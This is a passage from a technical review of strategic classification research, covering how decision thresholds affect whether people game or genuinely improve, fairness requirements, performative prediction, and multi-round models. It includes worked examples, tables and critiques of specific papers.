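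At or below the naive threshold, both *q*(*τ*) and *q*(*τ* − *r*) are at most one half. Rejecting the people who give up then reduces errors, as does the extra improvement by everyone else, so the joint threshold cannot be below the naive one.

The upper half of the ordering does not always hold. Raising *τ* above the gaming-only threshold adds errors because the rule then rejects people who are more likely than not to have a good outcome. But the extra improvement by everyone else removes errors, possibly more than are added. Shrivastava and colleagues miss this because of a sign error in their proof. They replace a probability in a negative term with a smaller one, which raises the total, but treat the total as having fallen.

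The ordering can fail. Suppose feature values are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and people will move up to 4 points. Let *q* start at 0 for a value of 0, then rise steadily to 0.5 at 5, slowly to 0.6 at 9, and steeply to 1 at 10. The gaming-only threshold is 9, and 30.5% of its decisions are wrong when labels follow the model. With a threshold of 10, only 17.6% are wrong, because everyone who reaches it is certain to have a good outcome.

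The full ordering does hold if starting values are spread evenly and *q* rises more and more slowly once it passes one half, as it does on an S-shaped logistic curve. The table gives an example with a logistic curve centred on 5, *q*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>5−*x*</sup>), and the same spread and reach as before. If nobody responded, 50% of people would have good outcomes.

| Threshold | Share of wrong decisions | Share of good outcomes |
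|---|---|---|
| 5 (naive) | 27% | 63% |
| 7.9 (joint) | 5% | 61% |
| 9 (gaming-only) | 8% | 56% |

The gaming-only threshold is nearly as accurate as the joint one here, though fewer people improve under it. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that, in their model, the gaming-only rule never makes more errors than the naive rule. The proof is sound and does not rely on the upper half of the ordering. They recommend the gaming-only rule to a decision maker who cannot estimate how responses change labels.

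### Training a rule on data from before people respond

A decision maker who wants the joint rule needs to know how people's labels will change, but has data only from before they respond. Shrivastava and colleagues estimate these changes as part of training.

1. Use one part of the data to estimate everyone's probability of a good outcome from their features.
2. Take a candidate rule and calculate each person's best response to it.
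3. Estimate the chance that this response turns a negative label into a positive one. If a person's probability of a good outcome rises from 40% to 70%, for example, the chance is (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 50%. People whose label is already positive keep it.
4. Compare the rule's decisions with these expected labels, adjust the weights and threshold to reduce the errors, and return to step 2.

They tested the method on four real data sets and one artificial one. Adult and ACS Income concern whether people earn more than $50,000, HELOC concerns credit risk, and Law School concerns passing the bar exam. The comparison includes an ordinary classifier, Levanon and Rosenfeld's method for agents who game, and Attias and colleagues' method for agents who improve. The table shows the percentage of wrong decisions after people respond.

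| Data set | Ordinary classifier | Expects gaming | Attias and colleagues | Joint method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 62.4 | **15.5** | 17.9 | 15.8 |
| HELOC | 38.9 | 32.5 | 25.7 | **22.0** |
| Law School | 5.3 | 30.1 | 5.5 | **4.7** |
| ACS Income | 40.6 | 19.5 | 36.1 | **6.4** |
| Artificial data | 36.6 | 21.1 | 8.1 | **6.3** |

The joint method made the fewest errors on every data set except Adult, where the method that expects gaming was slightly better. That lead persisted on average when Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the training with different random starting points. On Adult, the method that expects gaming also led more people to improve, 128 compared with 104. On the artificial data, Attias and colleagues' method led 238 people to improve, and the joint method led 192. The joint method's clearest success was on ACS Income, where 2,310 people improved, compared with 725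 under the method that expects gaming.

The comparison favours the joint method in some respects. Levanon and Rosenfeld's method assumes a different cost of changing features from the one the simulated people faced. Shrivastava and colleagues also ran a version with the matching cost, but left it out of their main comparison. On Law School, where about nine in ten people pass, the method that expects gaming made 30.1% errors. Accepting everyone would have produced only 9.1%, so that version suited the data poorly. Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that Attias and colleagues' method was designed for people who respond differently.

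### Does the link between features and outcomes survive?

The joint method assumes that people who raise a feature become like those who already had the higher value. This assumption holds for causal features that are independent of any hidden causes, but not for spurious ones such as the number of books in a home.

In the logistic example, if the feature is really spurious, the joint threshold of 7.9 makes 17% of decisions wrong, although the decision maker expects 5%. The gaming-only threshold of 9 would have made 14% wrong. The decision maker also expects the share of good outcomes to rise from 50% to 61%, but it does not rise.

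Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that data from before people respond cannot test this assumption, and that their experiments do not test it independently. In the experiments on real data, the model that supplies the method's estimates also generates people's new labels, so they follow the assumption by design. The experiments on both income data sets treat age as a feature that people can raise. Older people in the data are more likely to earn over $50,000, but people cannot choose to be older, and claiming to be older would not raise their pay.

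The results therefore show that the training method works well when the assumption holds. A decision maker relying on it would need evidence that each feature is causal, for example from an experiment. With that evidence, they could prevent the method from using spurious features, or treat changes in them as gaming, as Horowitz and Rosenfeld do.

### Why people may choose the dearer action

In Shrivastava and colleagues' model, agents do not choose between improving and gaming, since any response may or may not change the label. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, an agent can choose to manipulate (their word for gaming), improve or do nothing. Manipulation and improvement each have a fixed cost and add a random number of points to the agent's score. Improvement also always makes an unqualified agent qualified.

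Acceptance is worth 1 to the agent, so the payoff from an action is the probability of reaching the threshold minus the action's cost. In the main case, manipulation has a lower cost but improvement is more likely to produce a large gain, and the agent's best choice depends on the distance to the threshold.

In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's credit-score simulations, scores run from 0 to 1. Manipulation costs 0.2 and adds between 0.07 and 0.45 to a score, with an average of 0.26. For an unqualified applicant, improvement costs 0.3 and adds between 0.45 and 0.85, with an average of 0.65. With these inputs, their formulas give the following behaviour for unqualified applicants.

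| Distance below the threshold | Best choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.115 | manipulate | Manipulation is likely enough to succeed, and it is cheaper |
| 0.115 to 0.713 | improve | Improvement is much more likely to succeed |
| more than 0.713 | do nothing | Even improvement is too unlikely to succeed |

For example, an applicant 0.3 below the threshold has about a 38% chance of passing through manipulation, for a payoff of 0.38 − 0.2 = 0.18. Improvement is certain to get the same applicant through, for a payoff of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. An applicant only 0.05 below will pass either way, and so chooses manipulation, which subtracts less from the payoff.

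This pattern, one of three that Alhanouti and Naghizadeh identify, occurs when improvement costs relatively little. At moderate costs, a group of people further from the threshold also manipulate, because improvement is too costly for them and manipulation costs less and might work. At high costs, everyone who acts manipulates. The decision maker's threshold affects who falls into each range, but the pattern depends only on the costs and effects of the two actions.

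People improve in this model because manipulation cannot achieve the same result at a lower cost. Improvement costs more per attempt but less per point of score, about 0.46 compared with 0.77 with these inputs. Even if applicants could manipulate twice, at a total cost of 0.4, they would gain less on average than from improving once. In the original worked example, manipulation costs less per point and people can do as much of it as they need, so uncertainty alone would not make them improve.

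### How a stricter threshold can encourage improvement

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh compare a firm that ignores people's responses with one that anticipates them. They prove that the firm that anticipates responses sets a higher threshold under certain conditions on the scores, costs and gains. When the cost of improving is low enough, the higher threshold leads more people to pass by improving, including people who were already qualified. It also lets in fewer unqualified people who manipulate.

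This happens because a higher threshold puts people further below it. With the credit-score inputs, an applicant who is 0.1 below the threshold manipulates. If the firm raises the threshold by 0.2, the same applicant is 0.3 below and improves instead. A stricter rule discourages improvement only among people who were already near the limit of what they could reach.

The firm benefits partly because some qualified people whom the higher threshold would otherwise exclude get in by manipulating. As in Milli and colleagues' gaming-only model, qualified people therefore have to spend more to obtain the same decision.

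The proof requires restrictive conditions, including symmetrical score distributions and limits on how much the scores of qualified and unqualified people overlap. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh relaxed these conditions in simulations based on American credit scores from four groups. The share of borrowers who repay is 33.8% for Black, 57.0% for Hispanic, 76.0% for white and 80.5% for Asian borrowers. To compare Black and white borrowers, they varied the initial share of qualified people from 10% to 90% and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 people for each value in each group.

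When the firm anticipated responses, more unqualified people improved in both groups, especially if few people were qualified at the start. Fewer unqualified people manipulated, except when less than about a quarter of people were qualified, in which case manipulation rose slightly. The firm that anticipated responses sometimes set a stricter threshold than the firm that ignored them, but it set a lower one when most people were unqualified, because many of those who responded became qualified.

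The assumed gains may be much too large. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite reports that improvement adds 45 to 85 points to a credit score and manipulation adds 7 to 45, and convert these to gains of 0.45 to 0.85 and 0.07 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some of the reports appear to use ordinary American credit scores, which run from 300 to 850, so 65 points would be about 12% of the range, not 65%. Simulated applicants can therefore reach the threshold by improving from much further below it than real applicants probably can, which may make a strict threshold look better than it is.

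### When fairness rules weaken the incentive to improve

Lenders and employers may want their rules to treat groups equally. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh study two common requirements. Demographic parity requires the firm to accept the same share of each group. Equality of opportunity requires it to accept the same share of the qualified people in each group. To meet either requirement, a firm typically lowers the threshold for the disadvantaged group and raises it for the advantaged one.

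A lower threshold can lead members of the disadvantaged group to manipulate instead of improving. Suppose an applicant 0.3 below the threshold would improve. If the firm lowers the threshold by 0.2, the applicant is only 0.1 below it and manipulates. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that, under their conditions, a fairness requirement reduces successful improvement in the disadvantaged group and increases it in the advantaged group. This happens even if both groups face the same costs and gains, and differ only in their scores and in how many of their members start out qualified.

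In the simulations, a firm that ignored responses left Black borrowers less qualified when it adopted either requirement than when it adopted neither. It also failed to achieve the equality it aimed for, because it measured equality before people responded. A firm that anticipated responses did better. Under demographic parity, it lowered the threshold for Black borrowers only modestly, because it expected improvement to bring acceptance rates closer together. More Black borrowers became qualified as a result, and the firm lost less by meeting the requirement.

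This finding also depends on the assumed gains. Lowering the threshold lets people near it pass by manipulating instead of improving, but it can also bring people further away within reach, so that they start to improve. With the simulated gains, an unqualified applicant will improve from as far as 0.713 below the threshold. At a threshold near 0.5, even someone with a score of 0 is already within reach, so lowering the threshold cannot bring in anyone new. If real gains are smaller, many members of the disadvantaged group may start out of reach, and a lower threshold could lead more of them to improve.

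A lower threshold also benefits a disadvantaged group in ways that a count of people who improve leaves out. It spares qualified members from having to raise their scores, and it lets in some members who would otherwise be rejected. A decision maker may reasonably accept less improvement in return for these benefits.

Groups need not conflict if the decision maker can choose among separate criteria. Ahmadi and colleagues' algorithm finds the set of criteria that is best for every agent among all sets that no one games, so this set also maximises the number of improvers in whichever group has fewest. But the algorithm removes any criterion that even one person games, including one that many members of a disadvantaged group might have improved to meet. In *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025) study the related question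 of how far fairness in the useful effort that a rule encourages conflicts with the decision maker's own objective.

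## Repeated decisions before the multi-level models, 2019 to 2024

A bank may lend to the same customer several times, and a school tests the same pupils every term. When decisions repeat, what an agent does in one round can change where they start in the next. Someone who has learned to manage money still has that skill at the next application, whereas a person who rented an old credit account has to rent one again. Over several rounds, improving can therefore take less money and effort than gaming, even if it takes more in any single round.

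Most long-run models published before 2026 track how a population or the decision maker's data changes from round to round, but they don't represent the choice between improving and gaming. Two models, from 2021 and 2024, let the same agent make that choice over time.

### Populations that shift with the rule

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. The population's mix of features and labels depends on the rule in use, and the decision maker responds to these changes by regularly retraining the rule on new data. A rule is "performatively stable" if it is the best fit for the data it produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged.

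Suppose the average outcome is 10 plus half of whatever the model predicts. If the model first predicts 0, the average outcome is 10. Retraining then moves the prediction to 10, 15, 17.5 and so on toward 20, where prediction and outcome agree. If the outcome instead rose by 1.5 for each unit predicted, the predictions would grow without limit.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable rule with nearly the lowest possible loss under conditions that limit how strongly the model can influence the data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can also work when the influence is strong, if some part of the outcome, such as the intrinsic quality of an item, does not depend on the model. With a suitable penalty on large weights, the rule then converges to the direction of that stable part.

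Outside these conditions, retraining can settle on a poor rule. Suppose agents in the worked example can only game, their attributes are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the bank learns afterwards who was qualified. At a threshold of 5, everyone who starts between 1 and 5 fakes a score of exactly 5. The bank raises the threshold to just above 5, applicants fake the new score, and this repeats until the threshold reaches 7. The applicants who then fake a score of 7 started between 3 and 7, so half of them are qualified and the bank has no reason to go higher. It still misjudges 20% of applicants, although it would make no errors with a threshold of 9.

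Podimata points out that performative prediction makes assumptions about how smoothly the population shifts, instead of modelling what agents want. The framework can describe a population that games, one that improves or a mixture, but it does not explain why people choose one response over the other. In the original framework, the population also depends only on the current rule, so an improvement made under last year's rule has no effect on this year's population.

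Retraining is harder if the decision maker does not learn who was qualified. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) studies decision makers who have human labels for only some of their new data and let the current model label the rest. If the bank treated its own approvals as proof of quality, everyone who faked a 5 would enter the data as a good borrower, and the data would give the bank no reason to raise its threshold. Xie and Zhang track the share of people the model accepts, the share who are qualified and the gap between them. In their simulations, all three follow more extreme paths when people respond to the model than when they do not.

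### Who adapts faster

The models so far assume that the decision maker moves first and agents respond immediately. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order of play depends on which side updates more often.

Suppose an email provider retrains its spam filter every few hours, while spammers change their messages once a week. Today's filter will soon change, so spammers do better to choose messages that will get past the filter after it has been trained on them. In effect, the spammers move first and the provider responds. Zrnic and colleagues cite a real example from ride-sharing, where drivers have logged off together to create a shortage and returned once the pricing algorithm raised fares.

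In Zrnic and colleagues' model, the decision maker and the agents both learn from experience. They call the decision maker "proactive" if it updates more slowly than the agents and "reactive" if it updates faster. Under certain conditions, a proactive decision maker ends up at the usual equilibrium, where it leads, and a reactive one ends up at the equilibrium where agents lead. For logistic regression, a common type of classifier, they prove that both sides prefer the equilibrium where agents lead.

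That result assumes that agents can change their features but not their labels, so it covers only gaming. Fast retraining might spare qualified people some of the burden of a raised threshold. But it might be a poor way to encourage improvement, since people who need months to acquire a skill would have no fixed standard to aim for.

### Qualification and features that carry over

Liu and colleagues' 2019 model of investment in skills already let an institution update its rule as more people became qualified. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) tracks how the share of qualified people in each group changes over time. In its model, a person's chance of being qualified in the next round depends on whether they are qualified now and whether the institution accepts them.

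The long-run effect of a lenient rule is hard to predict because it depends on whether acceptance helps or hurts unqualified people, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 80% of qualified people stay qualified from one round to the next, whatever the decision. Unqualified people have a 20% chance of becoming qualified if the institution rejects them. If acceptance helps them, as a first job might, the chance rises to 50%. A rule that accepts 20% of unqualified people then leads to a long-run qualified share of 57%, and one that accepts 40% of them leads to 62%. If acceptance instead hurts them, as a loan they cannot repay might, their chance falls to 10%. The long-run qualified share is then 47% under the stricter rule and 44% under the more lenient one.

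Zhang and colleagues use this approach to compare rules that must treat groups equally, by demographic parity or equality of opportunity, with rules that have no such requirement. Qualification persists in their model, but transition probabilities take the place of people's choices about how to respond, and the model does not include gaming.

*Sequential Strategic Screening* (2023), by Cohen and colleagues, models a firm that uses several tests in sequence. An applicant must pass all of them but can change their features between tests, and the changed features carry over to the next test. A borrower might show a large savings balance to pass the first check, then spend it on clearing a card debt to pass the second. The borrower passes both checks without ever having the savings and a clear card at the same time. Cohen and colleagues call such responses "Zig-Zag" strategies and study how to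 design sequences that withstand them. Huang and colleagues note that this model does not distinguish honest from dishonest effort.

### Studying once and using it twice

Harris, Heidari and Wu (2021), in *Stateful Strategic Regression*, extend Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of effort to many rounds with the same agent. The teacher announces the grading rule for every round in advance. In each round, the student has one unit of effort, say an hour, to divide among studying, cheating on the test and copying homework. Some of the effort carries over. If *e<sub>t</sub>* is the effort put into an action in round *t*, and *Ω* is the share that carries over for that action, the student's features in round *t* depend on

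*e<sub>t</sub>* + *Ω* × (*e*<sub>1</sub> + … + *e*<sub>*t*−1</sub>).

Studying has a positive *Ω* because knowledge lasts. Cheating has an *Ω* of zero in the classroom example. The student wants the highest total score over all rounds.

Harris and colleagues use the case in which no rule worked in the one-round model. An hour of studying earns 1 point on the test and 1 on homework, and an hour of cheating earns 3 points on one of them. Suppose there are two rounds, all knowledge carries over, and the teacher gives the test and the homework half the weight each.

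| One hour of | Adds to round 1 score | Adds to round 2 score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying in round 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cheating in round 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Studying in round 2 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Cheating in round 2 | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The student studies in the first round and cheats in the second. No other weights would prevent the cheating, because an hour of studying always earns 1 and an hour of cheating on whichever piece counts for more earns at least 1.5. But the teacher still gets an hour of studying, which no rule could have produced in a single round.

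With *T* rounds, an hour of studying in round *t* earns 1 + *Ω*(*T* − *t*), so the student studies as long as *Ω*(*T* − *t*) is at least 0.5. If all knowledge carries over (*Ω* = 1), the student studies in every round except the last. If only a tenth does (*Ω* = 0.1), the student studies in the first five of ten rounds. The teacher can induce studying at the start by making the course long enough, however small the share that carries over.

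Harris and colleagues also give a general formula for the number of rounds required (Theorem 4.6), but it fails in their own classroom example. The formula assumes the teacher can use different weights to deter each kind of cheating, so it implies that a single round is enough. The teacher has to deter both kinds with one set of weights, and the classroom conclusion still holds when the formula is corrected to require this.

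A sequence of efforts is dominated if the student could do at least as well on every feature in every round and have effort left over in some round. Harris and colleagues prove that, as in the one-round model, linear rules (weighted sums) are enough to induce any sequence that is not dominated. Studying in both rounds of the example is dominated, because in round 2 the student could replace the hour of studying with 40 minutes of cheating.

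Harris and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the best sequence of rules when features rise in proportion to effort, even though a rule for one round also affects effort in earlier rounds. The method searches the convex set of efforts that the teacher can induce, then computes the weights that induce the best of them.

The best weights may change over time. When the cost of effort rises with its square, the teacher should put all the weight on one feature in each round, and may need to switch features during the course. A rule for a late round encourages lasting effort in all earlier rounds, so later rules should favour features that reflect what students retain.

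### The worked example over two rounds

In Harris and colleagues' model, the student benefits from every extra point, but the bank in the worked example gives only a yes or a no. Improvement that carries over between rounds can still change the outcome. Suppose the bank judges each applicant twice with a threshold of 5, each yes is worth 2, and improvement lasts for both rounds.

An applicant who is *d* points short can game twice, at a total cost of *d*, or improve once, at a cost of 0.8*d*. Improving costs less, and it is worthwhile for anyone up to 5 points short because two positive decisions are worth 4 in total. Everyone who starts between 0 and 5 therefore becomes qualified before the first decision, and the bank makes no errors. With a single decision at the same threshold, the bank misjudged 40% of applicants and nobody improved.

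The bank should also stop using the threshold of 9 that was most accurate in one round. At 9, only applicants who start at 4 or above would respond, so 60% of the population would be qualified instead of everyone.

Applicants improve here because they expect a second decision. Someone who applies only once or does not look ahead will still game. Harris and colleagues observe that earlier work on repeated interactions assumed short-sighted agents. In Bechavod and colleagues' model of retraining, for instance, people respond only to the current rule.

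### When improvement takes time to pay off

Improvement can also be at a disadvantage because it takes time. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement*, Xie, Tan and Zhang (2024) model people who make one effort at the start and then improve gradually. For example, a job applicant may learn the required material quickly but need months of practice to master it.

Each agent has a score *x* between 0 and 1 that measures how closely their mix of skills matches the ideal. If the agent starts at *x*<sub>0</sub> and makes an effort *k* between 0 and 1, the score after *t* rounds satisfies

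1/*x<sub>t</sub>*² − 1 = (1/*x*<sub>0</sub>² − 1) / (1 + *k*)<sup>2*t*</sup>.

Any positive effort eventually brings the agent close to the ideal, and more effort gets them there sooner. The decision maker accepts the agent once the score reaches a threshold. If reaching the threshold takes *H* rounds, the agent's payoff is 1/(1 + *r*)<sup>*H*</sup> − *k*, where *r* is the agent's discount rate for later rewards. A rate of 5% corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.95.

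Suppose an agent starts at 0.5 and the threshold is 0.9. At a discount rate of 5%, the agent's best effort is about 0.21, which leads to acceptance after roughly seven rounds. If the rate is above about 28%, delayed acceptance is worth too little to justify any effort, so the agent does nothing. Xie and colleagues find that, to maximize total improvement, a decision maker should set a lower threshold for less patient agents.

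In an extension of the model, agents can manipulate the score instead of improving. An increase faster than anyone could achieve honestly would reveal the manipulation, so manipulators imitate the fastest possible improver. Their manipulation cost equals the distance from their starting score to the threshold. With probability *P*, the decision maker catches them and never accepts them.

For a threshold of 0.976 and a discount rate of 5%, Xie and colleagues report who prefers to manipulate.

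| Probability of detection | Starting scores at which agents manipulate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.499 to 0.976 |
| 10% | 0.613 to 0.973 |
| 20% | 0.740 to 0.958 |
| 30% | none |

People who start far below the threshold would have to fake too much. When manipulation might be detected, people just below the threshold prefer to improve, because they need little effort and would lose a lot if caught. Impatience makes manipulation more attractive, since manipulating gets people accepted as quickly as the greatest possible effort would. The detection probability needed to deter everyone from manipulating therefore rises with the discount rate.

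In Harris and colleagues' model, studying can be better for the student than cheating because the same knowledge helps in several assessments. Xie and colleagues' agents are rewarded only once, when the decision maker accepts them, so their skills have no further use. Deterring manipulation therefore depends more on the risk of detection, and a bank that could not detect manipulation would have to rely on the cost of faking.

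A separate extension adds forgetting, but only for agents who do not manipulate. Their skills settle somewhere between the starting mix and the ideal, so effort determines how far they can improve as well as how fast. An agent who starts at 0.5 and makes an effort of 0.35 can never get above about 0.77.

Xie and colleagues go too far in concluding that no agent would make an effort greater than 0.35 and that people may therefore never qualify for demanding tasks. With a threshold of 0.9 and a discount rate of 1%, the same agent could make an effort of 0.6, gain acceptance after six rounds and end up with a payoff of about 0.34. Any effort below about 0.56 would never lead to acceptance. Forgetting makes demanding standards harder to reach, but patient people may still find them worth reaching.

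### How new were the 2026 models?

In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, Huang and colleagues claim to be the first to model both responses over the long run. They base this claim on a review of earlier work, all of which they say assumes a "singular effect" of agents' actions. The review leaves out *Stateful Strategic Regression* and Xie, Tan and Zhang's paper.

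The claim is wrong about long-run research in general. Five years earlier, Harris and colleagues had modelled one agent who chooses between studying and cheating over many rounds. Xie and colleagues had also modelled a choice between gradual improvement and manipulation. The description does not quite fit performative prediction either, which leaves the kind of response open.

The two earlier models still lacked several elements, and Xie and colleagues never combined their two extensions.

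| | Harris and colleagues | Xie and colleagues, with manipulation | Xie and colleagues, with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can improve or game | yes | yes | improve only |
| Rewards | a score in every round | one acceptance | one acceptance |
| Yes-or-no decision | no | yes | yes |
| Discounting of later rewards | no | yes | yes |
| Loss of skill | a fixed share, lost once | no | yes |
| Levels | no | no | no |

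Discounting and loss of skill reduce the advantage that repetition gives to improvement. In the two-round version of the worked example, a point of improvement costs 0.8 and saves 0.5 of gaming in the second round, for a net cost of 0.3. If only half of each point survived to the second round, the saving would be 0.25 and the net cost 0.55. That is more than the 0.5 cost of gaming, so applicants would go back to gaming. The same would happen if improvement lasted but applicants gave the second round only half as much weight as the first.

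In Harris and colleagues' model, the effect of past effort cannot keep decaying from round to round. A student who retains half of an hour's study in the next round still retains that half ten rounds later. Harris and colleagues suggest discounting accumulated effort as future work.

The companion paper, *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, gives a fairer account of Harris and colleagues' *Stateful Strategic Regression*. Huang and colleagues call it the most relevant earlier work and say that it lacks discounting, loss of skill and a progression of classifiers. The appendix repeats the statement about a singular effect but drops the word "first". The references again omit Xie, Tan and Zhang's paper. Xie and colleagues had listed *Stateful Strategic Regression* among models of improvement, although its main example includes two kinds of cheating.

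Huang and colleagues' narrower claim, to have the first multi-stage model with both improvement and gaming, is easier to defend. Their stages are levels of increasing difficulty and reward, and an agent can move up or down between them. Cohen and colleagues modelled a sequence of tests but did not separate improvement from gaming. Harris and colleagues modelled both responses and allowed a different rule in each round, but a student's score in one round did not affect which rule came next. Xie and colleagues suggested that teachers break a distant goal into several quizzes to keep students motivated, which is close to the idea of levels, but they did not model it.

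## How a far-sighted agent chooses between improving and gaming

Repeated decisions give people a reason to improve, but forgetting and impatience weaken that reason. In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, Huang and colleagues model both effects with a series of levels, where agents can improve or game in every round. They derive a condition under which improvement is never worthwhile. For a single threshold, they describe which agents improve, game or give up.

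### A ladder of tests

The levels run from 1 to *L*, and each level above the first has its own, higher threshold. Each round goes as follows.

1. The agent starts the round at some level with an attribute of *x*.
2. The agent chooses *a* points of improvement, at a cost of *c*⁺ each, and *g* points of gaming, at a lower cost of *c*⁻ each. These change the attribute and the score as in the worked example.
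3. An agent whose score reaches the next level's threshold moves up one level (promotion). An agent who falls short of the current level's threshold moves down one (relegation). Anyone in between stays put.
4. The agent receives a reward for the new level *l*, equal to *r*(*l* − 1). Level 1 therefore pays nothing, level 2 pays *r* and level 3 pays 2*r*.
5. Before the next round, the attribute changes to *γ*(*x* + *a*) + *δ*(*l* − 1).

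The retention factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the attribute that carries over to the next round. The leg-up effect *δ* is the gain from having a higher level. Huang and colleagues give the example of a student who does well in one exam, gets more attention from the teacher as a result, and learns more before the next.

The agent plans for an endless series of rounds and maximises

Σ *β<sup>t</sup>* × (reward in round *t* − *c*⁺*a<sub>t</sub>* − *c*⁻*g<sub>t</sub>*), summed over *t* = 0, 1, 2, …

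The discount factor *β*, also between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to the next round relative to this one. An agent who is indifferent between improving and gaming chooses to improve.

With only two levels, an agent's level in each round depends only on whether their score reaches a single threshold. The model is then the yes-or-no decision from the worked example, repeated for ever.

### The long-run price of improvement

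A point of improvement costs *c*⁺ today. In the next round *γ* of that point is left, so an agent who wants to keep the same attribute can buy *γ* fewer points then. This saves *γc*⁺ in the next round, which is worth *βγc*⁺ today. The net cost of having one more point for one round is therefore

(1 − *βγ*)*c*⁺.

This is the long-run price of improvement. Gaming leaves nothing behind, so its price is always *c*⁻.

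Economists calculate the cost of using a durable good in a similar way. In the "user cost" approach, as the economist Diewert describes it, one imagines buying the good at the beginning of a period and selling it at the end, and the difference is the cost of using it. According to the encyclopedia entry *user cost*, Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson derived the formula for capital assets in 1967. An agent cannot sell a skill, but what remains of it at the end of the period replaces a purchase they would otherwise need.

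Huang and colleagues prove in Proposition 2.1 that if the long-run price of improvement is higher than the price of gaming, the agent never improves, whatever thresholds the decision maker sets. Their proof rewrites the agent's decision problem in terms of the long-run price, but a simple swap gives the same result, starting from any plan that includes a point of improvement in some round.

1. Replace that point with a point of gaming. The score is unchanged, and the agent saves *c*⁺ − *c*⁻.
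2. The agent starts the next round with *γ* points less. Buying them back through improvement costs *γc*⁺ then, or *βγc*⁺ today.
3. From there on, the agent's attribute is the same as in the original plan, and so is every decision.

The swap saves (1 − *βγ*)*c*⁺ − *c*⁻ in total. If this is positive, the original plan was not the best one, so no best plan includes improvement.

In the worked example, improvement costs 0.8 per point and gaming costs 0.5. If the discount factor *β* and the retention factor *γ* are both 0.8, the long-run cost of improvement is (1 − 0.64) × 0.8 = 0.288, which is below the cost of gaming. If *β* falls to 0.3, the long-run cost rises to (1 − 0.24) × 0.8 = 0.608, which is above the cost of gaming, so agents do not improve. The two costs are equal when *βγ* is 0.375, so with a retention factor of 0.8, agents need a discount factor of at least about 0.47 to improve.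 An agent who ignores the future has a *β* of 0 and faces the full cost of 0.8, which is why no threshold could induce improvement in the one-round model.

The leg-up effect does not appear in this condition because it adds the same amount to the attribute of everyone at a given level, so an extra point of improvement does not increase it. Huang and colleagues also consider skills that build on each other, where an extra point today can add more than a point to the next round's attribute. In Proposition 6.1 they replace *γ* with the largest amount an extra point can add. If that amount were 1.1 in the worked example, the long-run price would be only (1 − 0.88) × 0.8 ≈ 0.10.

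### The worked example over many rounds

Suppose the bank sets a threshold of 5 and each yes is worth 2 to the agent. There is no leg-up, and *β* and *γ* are 0.8. An agent whose attribute was 5 last round now has 4. They can restore the lost point for 0.8 in every round, or game for as long as gaming is worth the cost.

| Round | Net gain from improving | Gaming agent's attribute | Points faked | Net gain from gaming |
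|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 3.20 | 1.80 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 2.56 | 2.44 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 2.05 | 2.95 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.64 | 3.36 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 1.31 | 3.69 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 3.95 | 0.02 |
| 8 onwards | 1.20 | 0.84 and falling | 0 | 0 |

Gaming benefits the agent more than improving does in the first round but less in every later one, because the agent has to fake more points each time. By the eighth round, the effort of faking a pass would exceed the 2 that a pass is worth. With later rounds discounted, improving is worth 1.2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 6.0 in total and gaming about 3.3.

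Gaming once and then returning to improvement is also a mistake, though a smaller one. It is worth 5.788, which is 0.212 less than improving throughout. The loss is the difference between the effort of gaming, 0.5, and the long-run effort of improvement, 0.288.

Even an agent who starts at 0 improves. Improving costs 4 in the first round and earns a yes worth 2, and the agent then gains 1.2 in every later round. The total value is −2 + 0.8 × 6 = 2.8, and the agent is ahead by the fourth round. Holding an attribute of *τ* costs this agent the equivalent of 0.288*τ* per round, so improving is worthwhile as long as 0.288*τ* is at most 2. The highest threshold the agent will meet is therefore about 6.9.

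An agent who starts with some of the attribute needs to buy less of it. Starting at *x* saves 0.8*x*, so meeting a threshold of *τ* for ever is worth

5 × (2 − 0.288*τ*) + 0.8*x*,

where the 5 is 1 ÷ (1 − *β*). At the gaming-only threshold of 9, this is positive only for agents who start above 3.7. If attributes are spread evenly from 0 to 10, 37% of the population give up and their attributes decay towards 0. The other 63% end up with an attribute of 9. The bank still makes no errors, because everyone it rejects is unqualified. But with a threshold anywhere from 5 to 6.9, it would also make no errors, and the whole population would become and remain qualified.

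If *β* is 0.3, agents only game. The bank therefore needs the threshold of 9 again, and nobody replaces the attribute they lose. The qualified share falls from 50% in the first round to 37.5%, 22% and 2% in the next three, and from the fifth round on nobody is qualified.

These results depend on the series having no known end. If agents knew which round was the last, they would game in it, as Harris and colleagues' student does. In the second-to-last round, a point of improvement would save 0.8 points of gaming in the last, a saving worth 0.32 today. The net cost of improving would be 0.48, just below the 0.5 cost of gaming, so agents would still improve in that round and in earlier ones.

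### Who improves, who games and who gives up

Theorem 3.2 in Huang and colleagues describes the agent's best response for two levels when the threshold is at least *δ*/(1 − *γ*). Without a leg-up, the theorem covers every threshold. The table shows the responses their formulas give in the worked example for *β* = *γ* = 0.8. Agents who start at or above the threshold do nothing until their attribute falls below it.

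| Threshold | Agents who improve | Agents who game | Agents who do nothing | Where attributes end up |
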